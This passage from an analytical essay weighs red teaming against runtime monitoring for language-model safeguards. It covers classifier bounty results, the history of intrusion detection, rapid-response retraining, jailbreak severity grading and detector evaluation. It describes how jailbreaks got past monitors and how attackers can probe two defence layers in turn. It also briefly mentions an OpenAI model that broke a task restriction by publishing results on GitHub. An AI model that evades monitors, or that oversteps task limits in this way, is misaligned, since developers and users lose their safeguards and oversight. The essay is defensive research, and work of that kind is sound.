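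| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The rate falls with each version, but the counts are too small to prove much. At the first version's rate, red-teamers would be expected to find about 4.2 vulnerabilities (13 × 226/695) in the 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. They found 2. If the new classifier were no better than the old one and the number found varied at random around 4.2, they would still find 2 or fewer about one time in five.

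The final version's result is no more certain. By reasoning similar to the rule of three, one success in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24 per million, which is higher than the rate measured for the first version.

Across the three newer versions combined, red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, where the old rate would give between 18 and 19. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The improvement was probably real, but these numbers don't show which change produced it.

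Even this calculation is generous, because it treats queries as independent trials, although one person may send thousands of them while refining a single attack. The versions also guarded different models, and before testing the two-stage version Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with marking schemes. The higher reward and the sample questions probably led to stronger attacks on the later versions, so the comparison may make them look weaker than they are.

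The time needed to find an attack supports the same conclusion, though less consistently. Four attacks on the first version got harmful answers to all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight questions.

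The saving in computation is much better established, since it doesn't depend on a few rare events. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The fall in refusals is less impressive than the 87% that Anthropic advertises, from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the 0.38% comes from the system that Sharma and colleagues tested on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged 0.073% of live traffic, and the final system flags slightly more than the two before it.

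### Evidence that came from attackers

The bounty results also depend on who takes part. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, and a criminal group with similar skills might do the same. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' success only in a footnote, but a potential user can learn more about the two-stage version from it than from the count of five.

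All of this evidence that the monitor stops attacks comes from red teaming. The month of live traffic showed how often the system would raise an alarm, but not how many attacks it missed. Red-teamers also found the weakness that led to the exchange classifier and supplied the 7,000 exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues used to compare probes.

During the first bounty programme, one participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the whole system and keep hiring human red-teamers, because a classifier can overfit to a limited set of automated tests.

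Developers still depend on red-teamers to find out how well a monitor works, so monitoring avoids the problem of attacks that cannot be listed less fully than its advocates suggest.

### What later models use

Anthropic still uses this design. The system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity misuse and a second classifier that decides together with the probe. The training data are now weighted towards long agent tasks, where Anthropic expects most large-scale abuse.

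Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfectly robust. A public bounty programme on a very similar system received about 100,000 attempts and produced two successful jailbreaks, each limited to one fairly simple task. Participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back, completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Claude Opus 4.8, which has weaker safeguards.

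UK AISI got further than the bounty participants. Within a few hours, its red team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. These were interim results, and the institute was still improving the attack when Fable 5 came out.

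Fable 5.1, which followed in September, has the same two stages. According to its system card, the probe now passes on anything related to cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic described Fable 5's probe as passing on suspicious traffic. This is closer to OpenAI's approach with GPT-5, in which a fast classifier first checked whether a conversation was about biology, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Filtering by topic leaves less room for error because the filter doesn't need to recognise an attack, but it sends more innocent traffic to the second classifier, which takes more compute.

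Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It defines this as a jailbreak that is easy to find, easy to turn into a real attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that an expert team took weeks to develop and kept to itself might not qualify.

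## The warning from intrusion detection

Computer security faced a similar choice in the 1980s. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, considered it infeasible to close every security loophole, and added that no combination of technologies could stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. Auditing, or reviewing records of what people had done on the computer, was therefore the last line of defence. Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring language models on similar grounds. Sceptics can accept this argument and still doubt that monitoring works, because of what happened when researchers tried to build intrusion detectors.

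### Looking for abnormal use

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) was a study for a client whose computers already kept usage records, originally for billing. These records were useful mainly for spotting unauthorised access to files. The company proposed learning each user's normal range for measures such as time of day, session length and amount of data, and alerting a security officer to departures from it.

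The study ranked three kinds of internal intruder by how hard they are to detect. The easiest is the "masquerader", who uses someone else's password. The masquerader's activity adds to the owner's, so it may show up as work at odd hours or in unusual volume. A legitimate user who misuses authorised access is harder to detect. Copying a great many records should be noticeable, but the company thought no satisfactory statistical method would catch somebody who took two extra records or printed Snoopy calendars. The hardest to detect is the "clandestine user", who has enough control of the machine to keep the activity out of its logs.

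Most people who misuse a chatbot are closer to the legitimate user than to the masquerader, because they have valid accounts and send ordinary-looking messages at ordinary times. The 1980 study predicted that a method based on unusual behaviour would have difficulty detecting such users. It also noted that the method needs users to have regular habits, because no hour is abnormal for someone who may work at any hour of any day.

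Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the idea into a general design. One of its tests takes the mean and standard deviation of some measure of a user's past activity, and raises an alarm when a new value lies more than d standard deviations from the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most 1/d², whatever the shape of the distribution. Suppose an employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If d is 4, opening more than 80 files raises an alarm, which will happen on at most one normal day in 16.

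This calculation doesn't include a description of any attack, so people hoped it would detect new ones. According to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, anomaly detection promised to catch novel attacks and abuses that are hard to write into a policy, while signatures promised to catch known attacks quickly and efficiently. Two papers proposed combining the two methods as early as 1988.

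### Monitoring programs instead of people

Early anomaly detectors mostly profiled people. According to *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), critics often complained about the false alarms caused by people's erratic behavior. Programs behave more consistently than people do. A mail server, for example, repeats a few jobs, usually in nearly the same way.

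In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. They recorded only the order of the calls and ignored details such as which file the program opened.

In their example, a normal run of a program consists of eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. For each call, the method records which calls came one, two and three places later:

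| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

If the fourth call in a later run is open instead of mmap, the run contains four pairs that are missing from the table: open followed immediately by open, open followed two places later by getrlimit, open followed three places later by open, and read followed two places later by open. A run of L calls, compared up to k places ahead, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so 4 of 18 pairs, or 22%, are abnormal.

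Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages designed to cover as many normal variations as possible. The program made over 1.5 million system calls, but the table for a window of six calls needed only about 1,500 entries. In a sample of 10,000 calls, almost all the new patterns appeared within the first 3,000.

They then ran real attacks that had not been used to build the table. With a window of 11 calls, one attack on sendmail produced 5.2% abnormal sequences, and four runs of another produced between 1.7% and 5.3%. A third attack on sendmail produced only 0.3%. An attack on lpr, the printing program, produced 2.2% when checked against lpr's own table.

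This was evidence that a monitor could detect attacks without a description of them. But the experiment also included a harmless fault, a forwarding loop in which two email accounts keep passing the same message back and forth. The loop produced 2.3% abnormal sequences, more than the weakest attack and more than one run of another. A threshold high enough to ignore the loop would have missed both. In 2008, Forrest and colleagues described detecting such faults as an extra benefit of the method. That benefit is probably greater for an administrator who wants to know about failed print jobs than for one who only wants to know about intruders.

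The experiment showed very little about false alarms in ordinary use. The researchers had added every normal variation they could think of to the table, so normal messages produced no mismatches. They also expected to miss any attack in which the program made its usual calls, including when an intruder used someone else's account.

### A test on real activity

The next step was to use records from working computers. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared four ways of learning what is normal, using live and artificial data from several programs.

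The simplest method stored every sequence of six calls that appeared in the training data. In use, it counted how many of the last 20 sequences were not on that list and raised an alarm if the count reached a threshold. The researchers counted over a short stretch because attacks tended to produce clusters of unfamiliar sequences, while a single unfamiliar sequence could easily be a normal pattern that was absent from the training data.

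The second method also treated very rare sequences as suspicious. The third learned rules that predicted the last call in a sequence from the earlier ones. The fourth was a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of producing particular calls. This model took about two months to train on the largest dataset, while the other methods took a few hours each.

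Three of the four methods reached an average detection rate of 96.9%, and the rule learner reached 95.3%. The hidden Markov model's extra computation improved detection little. These averages are probably too high, because the researchers had only one kind of attack for most programs and chose each method's threshold after seeing how many of the attacks it would catch.

False alarm rates varied much more, by orders of magnitude between programs for the same method. They were highest for sendmail, which is large and complicated, and for the printing program lpr at the University of New Mexico. The same program caused fewer false alarms at MIT. Warrender and colleagues suspected that this was because the New Mexico records covered 15 months and the MIT records only two weeks, so users and the network had more time to change in New Mexico. They estimated that one false alarm in 1,000 decisions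 would mean roughly one alarm every time a program ran, so a practical detector would need a rate well below that.

A later comparison of normal activity at the two universities found that only 29% of the distinct lpr sequences in the MIT profile also appeared in the New Mexico one. Forrest and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because an attacker who knows the program still doesn't know what is normal at a particular site. But each site has to learn its own profile and keep it up to date.

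Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of what to monitor mattered more than the choice of method. System calls were regular enough for even simple methods to work. Sana Security later sold Primary Response, a product based on the technique, so anomaly detection reached the market in this relatively narrow form.

### The DARPA evaluations

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the first large independent comparisons of intrusion detectors. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a test network that imitated traffic at an Air Force base, with hundreds of users on thousands of machines. In 1998, the laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Participating research groups received seven weeks of data for training their detectors and two weeks of data for testing them, and some attacks appeared only in the test data.

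Richard Lippmann and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, reported that the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the old attacks, depending on the category, with about ten false alarms a day. These systems missed roughly half of the new attacks in which outsiders gained access to a machine or put it out of service.

The 1999 evaluation used 58 types of attack, including some on Windows computers. Detection was again poor for new attacks, and every system missed ten of the types completely. The organisers said this was partly because signatures for old attacks did not generalise to new ones.

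These results are a better argument against relying on signatures than against monitoring in general, although people sometimes cite them for the broader claim. Lippmann and colleagues drew the same conclusion after the first evaluation, when they recommended research on finding new attacks instead of further work on rules. In 1999, they counted anomaly detection among the promising approaches.

The false-alarm figures are less reliable than the detection figures. In a 2000 critique, John McHugh objected that the organisers had not shown that their artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Real networks carry many harmless oddities, such as badly formed messages from faulty software. If the artificial traffic contained fewer of them, the detectors would have raised fewer false alarms in the test than in real use.

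The simulation could also make attacks too easy to spot. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found in 2003 that the field limiting how far a packet can travel took certain values only in attack traffic in the 1999 data. A detector could therefore have caught attacks by learning a quirk of the test network that would be useless anywhere else, and the result would have looked like a success for anomaly detection.

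### Why operators kept using signatures

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors, but network operators used signatures almost exclusively. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this in *Outside the Closed World*. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble known examples than at finding new things. A handwriting recogniser, for example, learns from many samples of every letter, but a detector of new attacks has no samples of what it is looking for.

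The title refers to the "closed world" assumption that anything unlike the known examples must belong to the other class. Anomaly detection relies on this assumption about normal activity, although no sample contains everything that innocent people will do.

Another of Sommer and Paxson's reasons was that mistakes do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. An online shopper can ignore a bad book recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Axelsson had already shown that false alarms are the main limit on a detector's usefulness when attacks are rare.

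Suitable training data are also scarce. Organisations are reluctant to share traffic records that contain private information, and researchers who obtain them have trouble confirming that the records are free of attacks. The shortage also makes evaluation difficult. When Sommer and Paxson wrote, researchers still relied on data from the DARPA evaluations, which were a decade old.

Network traffic is also extremely varied. Even basic quantities, such as the amount of data or the length of connections, can change greatly from one hour to the next. Averaging over longer periods makes traffic look more regular but may hide a short attack.

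Finally, a detector may correctly report that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is malicious. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues had already noted in *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection* (2003) that anomaly detectors could not tell an attack from an unusual but legitimate action. They tried to help by adding other information. For example, if a web server makes a strange system call and its memory and processor use also jumps, an attack meant to overload it becomes more likely. This significantly reduced false alarms in their experiments, which suggests that part of the problem came from looking at each measurement alone.

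The lack of deployed anomaly detectors is weaker evidence than a direct test would be. Operators may have preferred signatures because they take few resources to run and are easy to explain, even where an anomaly detector would have caught more. But Sommer and Paxson's explanation fits the experiments well. System-call monitoring worked best on simple programs and produced more false alarms as programs and their use became more varied.

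### Narrowing the target

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to decide exactly which attacks a detector should find and to choose measurements clearly connected to those attacks. They did not advise giving up on machine learning.

*Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks* (Kruegel and Vigna, 2003) describes a detector for web servers. Snort, a common signature-based system, already had 868 signatures for web attacks, out of 1,931. But new vulnerabilities appeared daily, and many organisations ran web programs they had written themselves, for which nobody else would write signatures.

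Kruegel and Vigna examined only the values that users pass to such programs, for instance the name that someone types into a login form, and built a separate profile for each program. One of their measurements was length. Names are short, whereas some attacks work by sending far more data than the program expects. If past values have mean length μ and variance σ², the system gives a new value of length l the probability

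p = σ²/(l − μ)².

This is Chebyshev's inequality again. Suppose names have a mean length of 8 characters and a standard deviation of 3. A name of 12 characters gets a p of 9/16, or about 0.56, which is unremarkable. A "name" of 200 characters gets 9/192², or about 0.0002. Kruegel and Vigna chose the inequality because its bound is loose, so only extreme values get a low p and there are fewer false alarms.

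Another measurement was how often the most common character appears, then the second most common, and so on, regardless of which characters they are. In normal text these frequencies fall gradually. In an attack padded with one repeated character they fall steeply, and in random-looking data they hardly fall at all.

The system's score is a weighted sum of 1 − p over all its measurements, so improbable values give high scores. By default, it sets the threshold 10% above the highest score in the training data. This is a simple way to limit false alarms, but it requires training data free of attacks. An unnoticed attack in that data can raise the threshold and make similar attacks easier to miss later.

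The measurements work because there is a reason to connect them with harm. A 200-character login name is suspicious in a way that a midnight login is not. But narrowing the target did not remove the general difficulties. A follow-up paper, *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks* (Robertson, Vigna and colleagues, 2006), still described anomaly-based systems as known for producing many false positives and providing little or no information about the type of attack.

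### Where learned detectors succeeded

Machine learning has since become standard in several parts of security, mostly where people can supply labelled examples. Email users report spam, cardholders dispute charges they didn't make, and antivirus companies collect malicious programs by the million. In each case, the detector learns from examples of both harmful and harmless items.

Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. The payments company Stripe announced in 2025 that a new model had raised its detection rate for criminals testing stolen card numbers on large businesses from 59% to 97%. These are the companies' own figures, and they include only the spam and fraud that somebody eventually recognised. But both services handle enormous volumes, and customers would quickly notice if false alarms were common.

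Endpoint detection products, which protect individual computers, typically combine signatures for known malicious files, classifiers trained on labelled files, and rules about suspicious sequences of actions. Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth published an open classifier of this kind, EMBER, in 2018. It caught about 93% of malicious Windows files in its test set while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. New malicious files can still share a great deal with older ones because attackers reuse code and techniques.

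These successes are consistent with Sommer and Paxson's argument. The detectors can catch new items as long as they resemble earlier harmful ones. The record of intrusion detection is therefore discouraging for monitors that look for unusual prompts, but much less so for harm classifiers such as those of Sharma and colleagues.

### Labelled examples of harm

Developers of language models can get training data more easily than network operators can. Network researchers had to wait for attacks or stage them, and each attack depended on a flaw in a particular program. Sharma and colleagues could generate as many examples as they needed from written rules.

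Artificial data can contain accidental differences between harmful and harmless examples, as the traffic in the 1999 DARPA evaluation did. If the model that writes the harmful conversations has a distinctive style, a classifier may partly learn to detect that style instead of the harm. Testing on more data from the same source would not reveal the mistake.

Anthropic's month-long trial addressed half of this objection by measuring a low alarm rate on real conversations. The detection rate still depends on red-teamers' attacks, which are more realistic than model-written examples but may differ from what a patient criminal would send.

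The advantage is smaller for harms that nobody has thought to describe. The OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub broke a restriction specific to its task, and a collection of examples about weapons or malware would not have helped detect the violation. OpenAI's newer monitor uses a broader description, which covers more cases but leaves more to the monitor's judgement.

### A monitor that can read

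The semantic gap is much narrower for language models. Forrest and colleagues' detector could detect that a program had opened a file at an unexpected moment, but not which file or why that mattered. Kruegel and Vigna's could detect that a value was too long. An analyst had to work out what had happened.

A monitor built from a language model can judge the meaning of the text itself. It can distinguish a question about how nerve agents affect the body from a request for instructions to make one, even if they share many words. It can also write an explanation for a human reviewer, such as which restriction an agent broke and at which step. Such explanations are a large improvement on the poor information about attacks that Robertson and colleagues complained of. A probe produces only a score, so a person or another model has to supply the explanation.

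The text of a request is not always enough to show whether it is an attack. A request for dual-use work, such as writing an exploit, raises a problem like that of the legitimate user in the 1980 study, but the monitor may have no record of what the user is authorized to do.

For most harms, then, runtime monitoring is more promising for language models than it was for networks. The exception is dual-use work, where a monitor must understand the request and also have reliable information about the user.

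### The variety of normal use

Normal behaviour is harder to define for a language model than for the programs that Forrest and colleagues monitored. They switched from monitoring people to monitoring programs because programs repeat themselves, and even then a complicated mail server caused many more false alarms than a simple program. A general-purpose chatbot's behaviour is as varied as people's and less regular than the mail server's. The same person may ask for a recipe, a translation and help with a tax form on the same day, and this variety doesn't indicate that someone has stolen the account.

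Normal use also keeps changing. A new product feature or a news event can produce millions of prompts unlike last month's. If 15 months of ordinary printing at one university caused problems for a detector, a profile of all chatbot traffic would probably need constant retraining. Retraining is also risky because the new data may include unnoticed attacks.

A harm classifier copes better with this variety because it doesn't have to treat unfamiliar requests as suspicious. Variety still makes harm classification harder, because the classifier has to judge those requests correctly. But developers can respond, as Sharma and colleagues did, by adding examples of the kinds of innocent request that the classifier gets wrong.

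Anomaly detection is more likely to work where a language model does a narrow job. An assistant that only looks up orders and issues refunds may call the same few tools in much the same sequence for every customer, so its actions should be almost as regular as a printing program's, even if the customers' wording varies a great deal. If it starts reading files it has never needed, that is a good reason to investigate, whatever prompt caused it. Zhang and colleagues' proposal to measure a query's distance from past harmless ones is also more plausible for an application like this than for a general chatbot.

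## The case for using each to improve the other

Some people argue against choosing between testing and monitoring because each supplies what the other lacks. Developers use the attacks that red-teamers produce to train monitors and measure their detection rates. Monitors can then detect real attacks that the red team missed. Two 1988 papers, one by Halme and Kahn and one by Lunt, proposed combining signatures with anomaly detection so that two kinds of monitor would work side by side. The proposal for language models goes further by using each discovery to change the next version of the whole system.

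### From one attack to a better monitor

The cycle starts when somebody finds an attack. This may be a red-teamer, an outside researcher or an employee reviewing flagged traffic.

One transcript is too little to train on, because the classifier could learn an irrelevant detail such as the topic. The developer therefore has a language model write many more examples that apply the same trick to other harmful requests, then retrains the classifier on these examples mixed with harmless messages.

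Retraining changes the detector's scores, so the old threshold may no longer be suitable. Suppose a threshold of 2 flagged 0.1% of ordinary traffic before retraining and flags 0.3% afterwards. The developer can raise the threshold until the detector again flags 0.1%, but then has to check that it still catches the new attack.

Finally, the developer adds the attack to a regression test, a collection of attacks that succeeded in the past and that every later version has to withstand. The collection should include variations that were not in the training data, since a detector might otherwise pass by memorising the examples.

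The same cycle can also reduce false positives. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer innocent questions, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In its tests, the update diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

Developers can also run the cycle before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers several versions of a system, from unprotected to fully guarded. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. The testing exposed weaknesses in prototype safeguards before users depended on them.

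### Learning from a single example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from seeing an attack once. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a classifier screening its prompts. For each strategy, they gave the defence a few successful attacks, sometimes only one, and had another language model attempt 1,000 imitations aimed at different harmful requests. They then measured how often new attacks succeeded, some using the same strategy on new requests and others using an altered version the defence had never seen.

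Retraining the classifier on the imitations worked best of the five defences. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for the altered ones.

Another defence had a language model write search patterns that match the attacks, in effect producing signatures automatically. It also cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on altered versions. Signature-based detectors had the same weakness in the DARPA evaluations.

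The imitations accounted for much of the classifier's improvement. When the researchers retrained it on repeated copies of the observed attacks alone, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, counting original and altered strategies together. With the full set of imitations, about 1.3% did. Which model wrote the imitations mattered less. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest reduced attack success by roughly 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

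Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The test slightly favored the classifier because the harmless training examples and the conversations used to count refusals both came from WildChat. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may simply have become better adapted to WildChat.

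The experiment also assumes that somebody notices the first attack. It supposes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it but not while the model is producing it, so the defence learns from attacks that have already succeeded. Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid response is more suitable when an attacker needs a long series of answers than when one answer can do great damage. They also warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks to evade it.

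Later work has tried to avoid the retraining. Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, built a guard that stores a model's activations from past attacks and past harmless prompts. When a new prompt produces activations h, the guard averages the most similar stored attacks to get a, and the most similar harmless prompts to get b. It provisionally labels the prompt a jailbreak if

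cos(h, a) > cos(h, b).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For example, if the similarities are 0.82 and 0.74, the prompt counts as a jailbreak. Two language-model agents then simulate an answer and check the label, and the guard stores the result for later use.

This makes updates fast, but the comparison with stored attacks is close to signature-based detection. Leng and colleagues added the simulated answer because a new attack can produce activations much like those of a harmless prompt. It is hard to tell how well the combination works, because their abstract gives an accuracy of 98% and their introduction an average of 85%. A guard that learns from its own verdicts may also repeat its mistakes.

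### Grading what outsiders report

Fable 5's first month was a full-scale trial of the cycle. Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found limited jailbreaks but no universal one. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in Firefox after five days of work, using a weaker model with an earlier version of the safeguards.

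Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of the bypass that Amazon researchers had found, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained the new classifier against Amazon's technique, and access returned on July 1. In this case, outside testers, not a monitor, made the important discovery after release.

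People disagreed about how serious the discovery was. Anthropic maintains that the bypass produced only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how researchers at Amazon and several other companies used jailbreaks that apparently yielded information useful for cyberattacks. It says the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

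The industry had no agreed scale for settling such a dispute. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four scales:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
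- Breadth is the number of distinct attack tasks on which it works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it.

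Anthropic illustrates the method with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have received a higher grade. Finding it today would be graded CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this standard, the Amazon bypass would also get a low score for capability gain if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. Anthropic's own scale conveniently supports its side of the argument, although Amazon helped to draft the scale too.

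The grade is meant to determine how quickly the developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The developer can then prioritise reports by grade and use the attacks to retrain its monitor.

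A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. That is sensible for deciding what to fix immediately, but it makes the grade a poor measure of how good the monitor is.

Grading also depends on outsiders being able to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must provide effective channels for such reports. Work on a common scale has continued. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities.

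### Multiplying two layers

A developer that runs this cycle has two layers of defence, a model that refuses most attacks and a monitor that looks for the rest. Suppose 1% of attacks get past the model and the monitor misses 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is correct if testers measured the 10% on attacks that had already got past the model. If they measured it on attacks in general, the multiplication works only if the two failures are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past the model is just as likely as any other to get past the monitor. Otherwise, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 1%. At 1%, the monitor misses every attack the model misses, so it adds no protection.

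Shared training data can make the failures overlap. If a developer trains both layers on the same red team's attacks, both will probably do badly on kinds of attack that the red team never tried. Here is an invented example with 10,000 attacks, 500 of them of an unfamiliar kind:

| | Attacks | Pass the model | Monitor would miss | Pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 9,500 | 10 | 600 | about 1 |
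| Unfamiliar kind | 500 | 90 | 400 | 72 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | about 73 |

The overall failure rates are still 1% and 10%, and the failures are independent within each row (90 × 400/500 = 72). But 0.73% of attacks pass both layers, about seven times the 0.1% you get by multiplying the two overall rates.

This is a problem for the cycle because feeding every discovery into both layers may give them the same blind spots. Developers can reduce the overlap by using different data or different kinds of detector, as Cunningham and colleagues did when they paired a probe with a language model. They can also avoid the multiplication by attacking the whole system at once, as Sharma and colleagues did.

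A separate problem is that attackers don't choose attacks at random. If 0.1% of attacks pass both layers, someone who tries them at random needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped each attempt needs about 110 in total, provided that variations of an attack that passes the model still work on the model. It takes about 100 attempts to find such an attack, and then about 10 variations to find one that also passes the monitor.

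Attackers also reuse attacks that work. If 1,000 of the next 10,000 attacks are copies of one successful jailbreak, about 1,009 (10%) will get through, even though neither layer has become weaker.

### Where the next dollar should go

Critics can fairly object that "do both" is not a plan, because a developer who can afford one more researcher still has to decide what that person should work on.

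If the layers fail independently, halving either the model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5% or the monitor's from 10% to 5% reduces the share of attacks that pass both to 0.05%. The developer should then choose between the two changes by weighing their expense and any extra false alarms.

When the model and the monitor tend to fail on the same attacks, it matters more which attacks an improvement covers. In the table, a monitor that caught 300 more of the familiar attacks would prevent almost no additional harm, because the model already stops nearly all of them. Catching 200 more of the unfamiliar attacks would prevent 36 of the 73 successes. A developer that judged the monitor by its overall detection rate would wrongly choose the first improvement, because it catches more attacks.

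A developer could estimate how many kinds of jailbreak remain undiscovered by comparing those found in testing with those found in monitoring, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose red-teamers find 40 kinds, reviewers of live traffic find 30, and 12 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is 40 × 30/12 = 100. Together they have found 58, so about 42 remain. A small overlap is a reason to search more. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same easy jailbreaks, which seems likely.

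Searching for jailbreaks is less useful to a developer that already knows of more than it can fix. A writer at AI Frontiers found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. The developers of such models would probably gain more from better defences than from finding more jailbreaks. They may not need new research, because the minimum standard proposed alongside *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* consists entirely of defences other developers already use.

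A developer pays for monitoring on every exchange, although a two-stage design like Anthropic's keeps that cost small. The cost of red teaming depends mainly on how many versions of the model the developer tests and how thoroughly, so red teaming is easier to justify for a model with many users.

How to divide the money also depends on the kind of harm. Testing should get more where a single answer could be catastrophic or where users can download the model and switch off its monitor, while monitoring should get more where an attacker needs weeks of help from the model.

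## Do detectors catch attacks nobody has listed?

A monitor adds most to red teaming when it catches an attack that the red team missed. Testers can't supply such attacks, but they can try detectors on published ones that the detectors haven't learned from. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tried five detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, using four open chat models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals:

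- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half harmful. It raises an alarm if the mixture of the two kinds among the prompt's nearest neighbours is unusual for a harmless prompt.
- A linear probe learned to separate the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe works out how training on the prompt would change the model, and compares this with the changes that safe and unsafe examples would cause.
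- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs of refusal.

The fifth detector is a baseline that uses only the text. It measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the text. Perplexity is high for gibberish and low for ordinary prose.

The harmful reference prompts came from public collections of harmful requests, not from the twelve families. MTK and the probe therefore had examples of harm but not of these disguises, much like a harm classifier applied to a new jailbreak.

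### Why a good ranking can mislead

Researchers often summarise the performance of such detectors with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise together as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

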